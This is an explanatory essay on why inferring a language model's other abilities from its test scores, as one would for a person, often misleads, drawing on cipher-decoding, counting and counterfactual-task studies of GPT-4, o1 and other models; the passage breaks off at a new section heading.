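# Expecting human-like abilities from language models: errors in prediction and evaluation

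## What a test score implies about a person and about a language model

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People tend to judge these programs as they would judge a student or a new colleague, by seeing one task go well or badly and inferring how well other tasks will go. This inference usually works for people, but it often misleads when applied to language models.

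Two events in November 2026 show the difficulty. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof working with Claude, Anthropic's model, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). The same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Google, included a picture of coffee mugs and the question of how many in the foreground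 had no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from more than one company got it wrong.

This combination would be almost unthinkable in a person, so universities don't test mathematicians on simple counting. The mug question doesn't show how common such errors are, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed in their trials. But the errors do occur, and the way developers build these models gives some idea why.

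### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected computing units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. At the start the weights are arbitrary and the output is noise. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", after which "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one.

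The size of the error is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of 4.6. A separate program works out how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, had about 175 billion weights. This stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and covers billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained specifically to answer questions.

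Developers therefore train it further. They show the model examples of good responses to instructions. They also ask people to choose between several responses, and reward the model for producing the kind people prefer. In mathematics and programming, software can replace the human judge. The model attempts a problem, the software checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct one. Models that learn in this way to write out intermediate steps before they answer are called reasoning models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes how models process images. Software converts the image once into a fixed sequence of units, much like words, and the model processes that sequence along with the text.

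Nothing in this procedure makes a model learn things in the order a child does. A child counts objects before adding numbers, and adds for years before starting algebra. A model is trained on first-grade worksheets and number theory papers together, and is scored on how well it predicts each. Reward training also favors some subjects, because it works best where software can check the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds the clearest gains of reasoning models in such fields, including mathematics and logic puzzles. Uneven abilities are roughly what one would expect from this training, though one can't predict from the training method alone where the gaps will be.

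Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. For example, GSM8K has more than eight thousand elementary-school word problems, and FrontierMath has hundreds of problems that range from undergraduate exercises to research. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. A benchmark therefore looks like a school exam, and readers interpret its results as they would exam results.

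### Why a score is informative about a person

An exam has perhaps forty questions, but an employer or a university uses the score to estimate how a person would do on the thousands of things the exam left out. Some facts about people make that estimate possible.

Human abilities correlate. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and psychologists have since found the same pattern across very different mental tests. The correlations are far from perfect, but a person's result in one area is still evidence about their ability in another.

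People also largely share an order of difficulty. Designers of tests build this into their formulas. In the simplest of them, the Rasch model, each person has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Someone with even odds of correctly answering a question of difficulty 3 must have an ability of 3, and so has a 95 percent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0. A question's difficulty, b, is the same whoever answers it, so a teacher can skip the easy questions with a pupil who has solved the hard ones.

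No human candidate has read most of what other people have written. A child meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, and language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Mitchell objects to giving models IQ tests or the bar exam mainly because these tests assume, among other unstated things, that the candidate has not memorized large parts of the internet or thousands of books. When a person answers an unfamiliar question correctly, they most likely worked it out. The same question may be familiar to a model, so whatever the test predicts about a person's career may not hold for the model.

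### The inference and its missing premise

Set out as an argument, the everyday inference from a model's success runs like this:

1. In people, success at task A goes with ability B.
2. The model succeeds at task A.
3. So the model has ability B.

The conclusion does not follow, because the opening premise is about people and the model is not a person. The argument also needs the premise that A and B are linked in the model as they are in people. The general form of that premise is the human-profile assumption. An agent's competence profile is the pattern of what it does well and badly across tasks, and the assumption is that a model's profile has the same shape as a human's, perhaps at a higher or lower level.

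Whether a language model that can do A can also do B depends on why A and B go together in people. Sometimes B is part of doing A. Long division by the school method requires subtraction, so any person or machine that uses this method must be able to subtract. In other cases, people have both abilities because they learned both growing up. A person who can advise on tax law can also read a clock, because the schooling that led to the first skill also taught the second, even though tax law makes little use of clocks. This kind of link gives no reason to expect both abilities in a model, which learned in a different way, so the expectation needs evidence about the model itself.

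When people infer a language model's other abilities from a test score, they seldom notice that they are assuming it resembles a person. Mitchell attributes this partly to the model's fluent conversation and use of "I", and partly to the phrase "artificial intelligence", which suggests an individual mind. Some scholars prefer to group language models with writing, libraries and markets, as technologies that give people access to what others have learned. Nobody would infer from a library's books on number theory that the library itself can count objects. The comparison has limits, since a library does not solve problems that its books leave open, but it shows how much the inference depends on picturing the model as a person.

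The human-profile assumption comes in several forms, and evidence against one need not count against another:

- Success carries over to near variants. A person who has solved a problem can solve it again with other numbers.
- Whoever can explain can apply. A person who correctly explains what a prime number is can say whether 15 is one.
- Whoever does the hard can do the easy. A person who proves theorems can count to ten.
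- Whoever fails the easy cannot do the hard. A person who cannot count to ten will not prove theorems.

"Whoever can do the hard task can do the easy one" and "whoever fails the easy task cannot do the hard one" are logically equivalent, and one person who can prove theorems but miscounts refutes both. As rules of thumb, they can differ in reliability because anyone can slip. Suppose that 100 people out of 1,000 can solve a hard problem, and that 95 of those 100 get an easy problem right, as do 895 of the other 900. Predicting that someone who can solve the hard problem will solve the easy one is then right 95 percent of the time. But only ten people fail the easy problem, and five of them can solve the hard one, so predicting that someone who fails the easy problem cannot solve the hard one is right only half the time.

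Someone who assumes that a model able to solve hard problems can also do easy ones will trust it with simple work that it may get wrong. The opposite error is to see a model fail at something easy and dismiss it, when it could have helped with a proof.

### Jaggedness, performance and competence

People usually call a model's competence profile "jagged" when it is uneven compared with the human one. The term comes from a 2023 experiment with management consultants, which described a "jagged frontier" between the tasks that AI could and could not do well. If the standard were a model's own order of difficulty instead, the human profile would be jagged, because people are good at spotting steam but have trouble with long deductions.

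Kelly and colleagues compared human and model accuracy on 19 kinds of elementary question and found a rank correlation of −0.64, on a scale where 1 means the same order of difficulty and −1 the exact reverse. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Some of the models' lowest accuracies were on counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people. The correlation would probably be less extreme for everyday questions, because the researchers wrote all the candidate questions to make models fail. The people and the models also answered slightly different sets of questions. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with giving each question a single value of b for both groups.

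A wrong answer can also mean either that a system lacks an ability or that it has the ability but didn't show it on the test. Competence is what a system can do under suitable conditions, while performance is what it does on a given test. A tired student who drops a minus sign performs below her competence in algebra.

A test-taker can also score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), which introduces an interview with Mitchell, describes Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but tapped out correct answers by responding to small, unintended movements of the person asking. Mitchell describes a similar case from 2018, in which a neural network classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy, but was more likely to answer "malignant" when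 the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers had appeared more often beside malignant lesions in its training images. Psychologists who study infants and animals have long designed control experiments to detect reliance on such cues, and Mitchell wants AI researchers to adopt their methods.

Repeated testing helps to tell a lapse from a missing ability. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions in families of four that require the same skill, and put each question to each model six times. If the failures came from a missing ability, a model that failed one question in a family would tend to fail the others too, but this tendency was weak. For each of the twelve strongest models, most families with any failure had failures on only one question, and the model solved the other three on every attempt. So these models mostly had the ability but did not always use it. Different models often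 failed the same question, however, which suggests that something in its picture or wording, and not chance alone, caused the failures.

### Mitchell's case and the argument from prediction

Mitchell writes that people who are good at one task are often good at similar ones, but that "this is not the case in the jagged landscape of AI." Besides the hidden assumptions of human tests, she gives three reasons why benchmark scores overstate models' abilities. First, the training data may have included the test items or close copies of them, which is called data contamination. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. Second, accuracy on a fixed set of items doesn't show whether the model can handle small changes to them. Third, a model may get the right answer for the wrong reason, as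 the lesion classifier did.

Mitchell's example of a small change is a word problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them a bit smaller than average. The size of those five doesn't affect the total, which is 190. Every model that researchers at Apple tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this than on the originals. Those models are more than a year old, and her general claim is too strong for the best current ones. The top five models in *Humanity's First Exam* answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, variants included, so success on one elementary item does predict success on a similar one most of the time. Her argument does establish that the prediction needs checking.

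The opposing view starts from the training objective. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview that a network which learns to predict text accurately is "learning a world model", a representation of the things, people and motives that the text is about. The kiwi problem illustrates the reasoning. No network can memorize the answers to all possible sums about fruit, so one that predicts the final number well over many such stories must have learned something that amounts to adding. The same reasoning should apply to text about physics or gossip. If this is right, the missing premise has some support, because a system that has modeled the one world behind all the text should have linked abilities for much the same reason that people do.

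Other researchers reject this. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Mitchell agrees that language training is not enough, because people learn by acting on the world with bodies and purposes of their own. The models of late 2026 cannot settle the matter, because they are trained on images and through rewarded problem-solving as well as on text.

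The argument from prediction is persuasive evidence that language models have a world model, because memorized phrases cannot explain how a program that began by guessing words could contribute to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the human-profile assumption also requires that world model to be detailed and sketchy in the same places as the human one, and a network improves its predictions most where its training text gives it the most practice. Sutskever does not seem to think that prediction has produced human-like abilities so far. Mitchell reports that in the fall of 2025 he said these models "generalize dramatically worse than people."

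## Simple ciphers and other rare versions of common tasks

A shift cipher hides a message by moving every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?", and moving each letter back one place recovers the message. A person who can undo a shift of 13 can also undo a shift of 2, probably more easily because there is less counting. The two ciphers are task variants, meaning versions of one task that need the same procedure but differ in a detail. The mildest form of the human-profile assumption is that success on one variant carries over to another.

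GPT-4's accuracy at decoding shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, depended heavily on the size of the shift. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested the model on 100 ordinary English sentences in each of the 25 possible shifts. The prompt gave the shift and an example of a sentence before and after encoding. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76 percent with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It decoded under 3 percent with every other shift, including 2 percent with a shift of 2. With that shift, "Well, if they don't come, so be it" becomes "Ygnn, kh vjga fqp'v eqog, uq dg kv", which GPT-4 decoded as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it."

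People write about shifts of 1, 3 and 13 more often than other shifts. Explanations of ciphers tend to start with a shift of 1, Julius Caesar used 3, and members of online forums use 13, under the name rot-13, to hide puzzle solutions. In C4, a large public collection of web text, these were the three most common shifts, and rot-13 appeared about 60 times as often as the shift of 2. Although rot-13 is by far the most common, GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not published, may contain a different mix of forum posts and explanations than C4 does.

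### Predicting errors from the training task

McCoy and colleagues expected a pattern like this before they tested for it. Many evaluations of language models start from an ability that matters in people, such as reasoning by analogy, and measure how much of it a model has. The researchers instead started from the problem that developers train the model to solve, which is mostly to predict the next word of internet text (autoregression).

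"Embers of Autoregression" calls its approach teleological, after the Greek word for a goal, and takes it from biology and cognitive science. Clark's nutcracker stores thousands of seeds each year and has to find them months later. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which relies much less on stored seeds. Someone who knew only how the two birds feed could have predicted that. The approach can also predict weaknesses. The mammalian spine evolved in animals that walked on four legs, and people, who walk on two, get back pain. If next-word prediction shaped a system that people now use for arithmetic and codes, some of its errors should likewise be left over from the original task, and these are the "embers" of the title.

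The researchers made three predictions:

- Task frequency: a model does better on a task that appears often in its training text than on an equally complex one that appears rarely.
- Output probability: a model does better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text in its own right, even if the rules of the task fix the answer and its likelihood should not matter.
- Input probability: a model sometimes does better when the question is a likely piece of text, but this effect is weaker and less regular than that of the answer.

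A more conventional test could easily have missed the effect of output probability. To find out whether a model can read rot-13, a tester would encode some normal sentences and count how many the model decodes correctly. Normal sentences are all fairly likely, and the tester would be unlikely to think of adding nonsense, because applying the rule to nonsense is no harder.

### Why a fluent wrong answer can win

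The prediction about output probability follows from Bayes' rule. A system that predicts text well should choose the output with the highest P(output | input), the probability of that output given the input. Bayes' rule rewrites this as

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input).

P(input) is the same for every candidate answer, so the best candidate maximizes P(input | output) × P(output). For a cipher, the first factor is the probability that encoding the candidate would produce the message received. The second is the candidate's output probability, which does not depend on the message.

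In principle, the first factor alone determines the answer. It is 1 for the right sentence, because encoding that sentence always produces the message, and 0 for any other sentence, which makes the product 0 however fluent the sentence is. But a neural network has to learn the first factor from examples, and its estimates are almost never exactly zero. Several candidates therefore have nonzero products, and the second factor can determine which one ranks highest.

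One sentence in the study read "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." In rot-13, "chanted" is "punagrq" and "changed" is "punatrq", so the two differ by a single letter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has read the letters nearly right and puts the first factor at 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.01 for "changed". People rarely chant names for security reasons, so the second factor might be 0.001 for "chanted" and 0.2 for "changed". The products are

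chanted: 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009

changed: 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002.

The product for the wrong word, "changed", is more than twice the product for "chanted", and GPT-4 wrote "changed". A more accurate reading of the letters would reverse the result, because "changed" has the smaller product once its first factor falls below 0.0045. A less unusual sentence would also reverse it, since the product for "chanted" would be 0.009 if its output probability were 0.01. The argument therefore implies that the effect will shrink as models learn a task more exactly.

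McCoy and colleagues argue that a system trained on this problem should behave roughly as if it carried out this multiplication, though they don't claim that it actually does. To test the idea, they took ordinary sentences and changed one word in each to a similar but implausible one. The test could easily have failed, because the theory predicted a particular wrong answer, the original sentence. GPT-4 and its smaller predecessor, GPT-3.5, wrote the original sentence more often than the correct one. In one case GPT-4 replaced "collaborate with otters" with "collaborate with others".

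The effect of task frequency follows from the same formula. A model that has seen few examples of a task has only a rough estimate of the first factor. In the extreme case, the estimate is about the same for every candidate, and output probability alone determines the answer. GPT-4's errors with rare shifts look much like this. With a shift of 10, it turned a sentence about a doctor of humanities who founded a university into "To be or not to be, that is the question" and the lines that follow. On average, its answers for that shift were 68 single-letter corrections away from the right sentence, compared with 3.4 for rot-13. A person who lost track while decoding would more likely leave gaps or gibberish, so a reader could at least tell that something went wrong.

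Output probability does not explain every error. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time". "Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", so output probability should have favored the correct word. The researchers think GPT-4 became more likely to use such words because the instructions mentioned ciphers and decoding.

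### The eleven tasks

The eleven tasks included shift ciphers, reversing the order of words, counting, sorting, forming acronyms, multiplying, applying a formula and giving the birthdays of public figures. Most have a simple procedure that works for every variant and input. The 2023 study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0.

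The researchers varied output probability by using three sets of sentences. The first had 100 sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The second replaced some words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length: "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" The third shuffled the words of the second: "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The researchers calculated the probabilities with GPT-2, an older model. They varied task frequency by pairing a common version of a task with a rare one, and for several pairs they counted how often each version appeared in web text.

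Language models process text in chunks called tokens, which are often whole words. GPT-4 might therefore have failed at ciphers because it had no information about individual letters. To test this, McCoy and colleagues asked the models to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token. GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8 percent correctly and GPT-4 spelled 99.9 percent. The effect also appeared when the models reversed the order of words in a sentence, which doesn't require information about letters.

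These are some of GPT-4's results:

| What varied | Task | Likely answer or common variant | Unlikely answer or rare variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output probability | Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Output probability | Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Task frequency | Translating English into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
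| Task frequency | Acronyms from first or second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Task frequency | Computing (9/5)x + 32 or (7/5)x + 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Task frequency | Sorting words from A to Z or Z to A | 80% | 32% |

Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". Its variants differ only in how they treat words that start with a vowel. For example, "and" becomes "andway" in one variant and "andhay" in a rarer one. Language models' accuracy differed greatly between these two variants, even though their outputs differ by only one letter in a minority of words.

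In some of these pairs, the rare task is also harder for people. Anyone who learned the alphabet from A to Z sorts more slowly in reverse, and picking out second letters takes more care than picking out first ones. Alphabetical order is mentioned in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order are mentioned at similar rates. In the study, GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82 percent of the time in ascending order and 80 percent in descending order, so sorting backward was not a problem in itself. The two formulas are even closer in difficulty, because multiplying by 7/5 is no harder than multiplying by 9/5, as the common formula does to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.

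When the researchers told GPT-4 that the common formula was the temperature conversion, its accuracy rose, although the arithmetic was the same. They used numbers above 500 that were not multiples of ten, so that the model was unlikely to have memorized the answers. GPT-4 may have had a general ability to compute the formula and used it mainly in a familiar setting, or it may have memorized the conversions for even unusual temperatures. Finding out which would require examining the training data. Oddly, accuracy also rose when the prompt opened with a sentence stating only that there was an input and an answer to return.

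Counting is the clearest case where the order of difficulty for language models conflicts with that for people. People find longer lists harder to count. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 counted lists of 30 letters correctly 97 percent of the time, but lists of 29 letters only 17 percent of the time. The number 30 is more common in text than 29. Across lists of 1 to 100 words, GPT-4's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with how common the correct number was and, ignoring the sign, 0.70 with how large it was.

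The score of 97 percent doesn't show that GPT-4 could count to 30. A system that wrote "30" for any list of roughly that length would do just as well on lists of 30 and fail on lists of 29. The same problem arises in any task where the correct answer is also the most natural guess, so a tester learns more from items whose answers are hard to guess.

Input probability mattered less, as predicted. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21 percent of likely sentences into rot-13 and 11 percent of unlikely ones, but the likelihood of the input made no significant difference in reversal, Pig Latin and acronyms. Input likelihood made a large difference for birthdays. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99 percent of the public figures mentioned most in web text and 23 percent of those mentioned least. A birthday can't be worked out from a name, so the model must have been trained on the date to answer correctly.

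The cleanest comparison in the study is between encoding and decoding in rot-13. These are the same operation, because the alphabet has 26 letters and moving 13 places forward or back leads to the same letter. Yet GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences and correctly encoded only 21 percent. Neither the complexity of the rule nor the choice of sentences can explain that gap, but output probability can, because the answer is an English sentence only when GPT-4 is decoding.

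### Harder for the model, never impossible

McCoy and colleagues predict only that some tasks are harder than others for large language models, never that a model cannot do a task. GPT-4's 2 percent accuracy with a shift of 2 is a result for one version of one model under one set of instructions. Claude 3 did well with some of the rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned something closer to the general rule, though its accuracy still jumped at a shift of 13.

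Comparing common and rare versions of a task also requires only that the models be tested the same way on both. This answers the most common objection, that the researchers asked for an answer without giving the models a chance to work it out. That would be a serious fault in a study of what models are unable to do, because a model can fail a test despite having the ability being tested. When the researchers did ask GPT-4 to work through the ciphers step by step, its decoding improved considerably, but it still did better with common shifts and likely sentences.

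A claim that one thing is harder than another is also difficult to refute. McCoy and colleagues hold that any setting with the predicted difference supports their claim, even if the difference disappears elsewhere because the model gets everything right. Evidence against the claim would have to come from tests in which a model makes many mistakes that don't follow probability. They found a few such cases, such as Claude 3's acronyms, where output probability had no significant effect. It had a significant effect in the other comparisons across five tasks and five models, except for Gemini 1.0 on ciphers, where every score was zero.

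A bigger gap is that no people took the tests. The researchers expect that people would be less sensitive to frequency and probability, because they can hold a rule in mind and apply it to any shift, but they say that only a direct comparison would establish this. Earlier experiments found that people also do better on a task they have practiced than on a similar new one. People also tend to correct odd sentences, so many would probably decode "building a bridge of their owl" and write "own". The difference between people and models may therefore be one of degree, and nobody has measured it on these items. Still, it seems unlikely that a person would read four out of five messages with a shift of 1 and three out of four with a shift of 3, but only one in fifty with a shift of 2.

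Users could not have learned about the problem by asking GPT-4, either. In September 2023 the researchers collected fifteen wrong answers from GPT-4 on counting, rearranging words and a cipher with a shift of 10. After each one, they asked it to rate the question's difficulty from 1 to 10, and it answered 1 every time. In one reply it called counting characters "a straightforward task for a computer program", which is true of most programs, although GPT-4 had just got a counting question wrong.

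### Writing out the steps

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out intermediate steps before answering. It helps because each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict what comes next. If the model has already written the letters "s, t, a, y", then "stay" is a very likely continuation. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) used shift ciphers to study what kind of reasoning this produces.

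Researchers encoded seven-letter strings by shifting each letter along the alphabet, using every shift from 1 to 25. The strings ranged from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". Without written steps, GPT-4 scored zero for most shifts. When a worked example led it to decode one letter at a time, its average accuracy rose to 32 percent. It was almost perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters. GPT-4 could evidently do the arithmetic, but the number version didn't require it to know each letter's position in the alphabet.

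Prabhakar and colleagues compared these results with those expected from different ways of solving the task. A system that applied the rule exactly would be right every time. If each step carried a small risk of error, accuracy would fall as the number of steps grew. A system that had only memorized examples would do well with rot-13 and badly elsewhere, and one that favored plausible answers would do better with real words than with nonsense.

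GPT-4 showed signs of everything except following the rule exactly. Its accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, then rose again between shifts of 20 and 25. This makes sense if the model can go either way around the alphabet, because undoing a shift of 25 takes only one step forward. Accuracy also jumped at a shift of 13, even though it requires the most steps, which is consistent with memorization. Accuracy ranged from 26 to 70 percent depending on how likely the answer was as a piece of text. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

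Accuracy per letter varied less than that range suggests. If errors on the seven letters were independent, getting 70 percent of whole words right would require 95 percent accuracy per letter, and getting 26 percent right would require between 82 and 83 percent. A moderate bias toward familiar words at each step is therefore enough to make the model get most unfamiliar words wrong. The results give some support both to the view that language models reason and to the view that they memorize, but the researchers' conclusion that GPT-4 did some of each, with noise, fits the data better than either view alone.

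*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that was not trained as a reasoning model. Asked to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, GPT-4o explained correctly that each letter had to move back three places, and then answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right. The first should have been the non-word "rakibo", but GPT-4o gave an English word instead. One example can't show a trend, but the theory predicts this kind of error. With ordinary text and a shift of 12, GPT-4o got 36 percent of the items exactly right in the best of three conditions, so it still had difficulty with rare shifts, as GPT-4 had.

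### What changed with reasoning models

Reasoning models are a harder test of the theory because they are trained on more than next-word prediction. They are also rewarded for correct answers, which should favor a procedure that works for every shift and every sentence. OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, was an early reasoning model. The same group soon tested it on part of their material and found large improvements but the same two tendencies (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*).

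When decoding ciphers, o1 was 47 percent accurate on the least likely sentences, which were shuffled words, and 92 percent accurate on the most likely, which were normal English. GPT-4 had scored 13 and 51 percent, so o1 did nearly as well on shuffled words as GPT-4 had on normal English. Output probability also affected o1's accuracy in Pig Latin, reversal and a task that involved moving articles.

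o1 did better on the common versions of two tasks than on the rare ones, but only when the tasks were made harder. On the original five pairs of common and rare variants, it had similar scores for both members of each pair. For example, it formed acronyms from first letters with 100 percent accuracy and from second letters with 99.9 percent, where GPT-4 had scored 76 and 3 percent. Scores this close to perfect leave no room for a difference to appear, which is known as a ceiling effect, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", so that o1 had to compare later letters, it sorted substantially better from A to Z than from Z to A. On less likely sentences, it did better with a cipher shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

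Token counts offered a second way around the ceiling. OpenAI hid o1's intermediate steps but reported how many tokens they took up. Psychologists use reaction times in a similar way, to detect that one question is harder than another when people answer both correctly. On all four tasks that varied output probability, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more for the rare variants of ciphers and acronyms than for the common ones, even though its accuracy was practically the same, so a user would have noticed only a longer wait and a higher bill. For the other three pairs of common and rare variants, token use barely differed.

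McCoy and colleagues read the outcome as support for their approach, since o1 improved where reward training should help and still showed traces of next-word prediction. That is reasonable, but many other results would also have fit the theory, since it predicts only which of two conditions is harder, not by how much. The size of the gap matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a model, and only testing that model can show whether it is 45 percentage points or a tenth of a point.

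Nobody appears to have published such a test on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026), tested small models. It gave versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 random strings of letters and measured which shift each model rated most likely. Random strings contain no evidence for any shift, so a neutral system would rate all of them equally. Each model had clear preferences, which differed between models. This confirms that small current models have built-in expectations about ciphers, which matter in the formula above whenever the evidence is weak. It doesn't show how well any model decodes a real message.

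The strongest models of late 2026 probably solve plain shift ciphers almost without error, since o1 already came close on likely sentences two years earlier. If probability still affects them, the effect should appear in how many tokens they use or on much harder items. Probability might also explain some of the isolated failures on elementary questions that Kelly and colleagues found, though they did not test this.

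Programming tools remove the problem for ciphers, because a few lines of Python undo a shift of 2 as reliably as a shift of 13. In informal trials, a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better on the eleven tasks. McCoy and colleagues accept this but argue that it supports their view, because the model seemed to need help from a system that doesn't predict words. The results for o1 weaken that argument, since training alone closed most of the gap between common and rare variants.

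Code helps less when no short program can produce the answer, as in copying a witness's odd choice of words or translating a sentence that says something unexpected. The experiments did not cover such tasks, but a bias toward likely text would do more harm there than in a cipher, because the result would read smoothly and nobody could check it by rule. McCoy and colleagues advise caution when a task is rare in the training text or the right answer is an unlikely string of words. One way to test a current model for this bias is to change a few instances of "others" to "otters" in a document, have the model copy it, and count how many "otters" remain.

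## Familiar test questions with one detail changed

Another way to find out why a language model does well on a test is to change one detail of the test and see whether the score falls. Teachers do this when they put new numbers into a textbook problem to catch pupils who memorized the solution. A model with a general method should score about the same, while one that has learned only the usual answers, or a method that works only in the usual setting, should score lower.

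But a score can also fall because the new question is harder or ambiguous. Failure on the variant is evidence of recall only to the extent that someone who understood the original question would also pass the variant. Most disputes over altered tests are about whether such a person would pass.

### Adding in base 9

People normally write numbers in base 10, where each place is worth ten times the place to its right. In base 9, each place is worth nine times the place to its right, and the digits run from 0 to 8. To add 27 and 62 in base 9, a person first adds 7 and 2 to get nine, which is written "10" in base 9, so they write 0 and carry 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine again, and the sum is 100. In base 10, the same digits add up to 89. Children learn the same procedure in elementary school, except that they carry at ten instead of nine.

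In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave four models 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases. Working step by step, GPT-4 got 98 percent right in base 10 and 39 percent in base 9. Answering directly, it got 100 percent right in base 10 and 23 percent in base 9. GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 all scored below 10 percent in base 9.

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the question and w is the set of conditions that everyone takes for granted, such as base 10. Ordinary tests change only x, but the researchers changed w for eleven tasks and called the results counterfactual tasks. In one, GPT-4 had to work out what a program would print in an invented language that is identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

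A low score would mean little if the model had misunderstood the new condition, so the researchers added simple comprehension checks. For base 9 they asked which number comes next after a given one, and for chess with the knights and bishops swapped they asked where those pieces start. These are some of GPT-4's results when it worked step by step:

| Task | Changed condition | Usual version | Changed version | Comprehension check |
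|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Working out what a program prints | Lists start at 1 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One rule inverted | 100% | 61% | 96% |
| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

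In the chess test, half of the openings were legal, so guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-4 scored barely higher, even though it always identified the pieces' positions correctly.

Some of the changed versions may be harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that sums in base 9 have more digits on average. But difficulty can't explain the differences between bases. Sums in base 8 have even more digits, yet GPT-4, answering directly, got 82 percent of them right, compared with 23 percent in base 9. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, and hardly anyone uses base 9, so the gap looks like the same effect of task frequency seen with ciphers.

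GPT-4 could have added two-digit numbers in base 10 by recalling the answers, since there are only 8,100 possible pairs. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and GPT-4 still got 83 percent of those sums right in base 10, so it must have had a method for most of them. That method was tied to base 10, since GPT-4 got just 15 percent right in base 9.

GPT-4 also seems to have had much of a general method that it didn't use. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, accuracy on two-digit sums in base 9 rose from 39 to 88 percent. In base 8, a single example raised it from 60 to 97 percent. So few examples couldn't have given the model the answers to a thousand other sums. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting coexist, and they found that models with higher scores on the usual tasks mostly had higher scores on the changed ones too. They also argue that no prompt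 is likely to close the gap between the two completely. That was a fair guess about GPT-4, but models that contribute to research mathematics probably no longer have trouble with base 9.

### New numbers and irrelevant clauses in school problems

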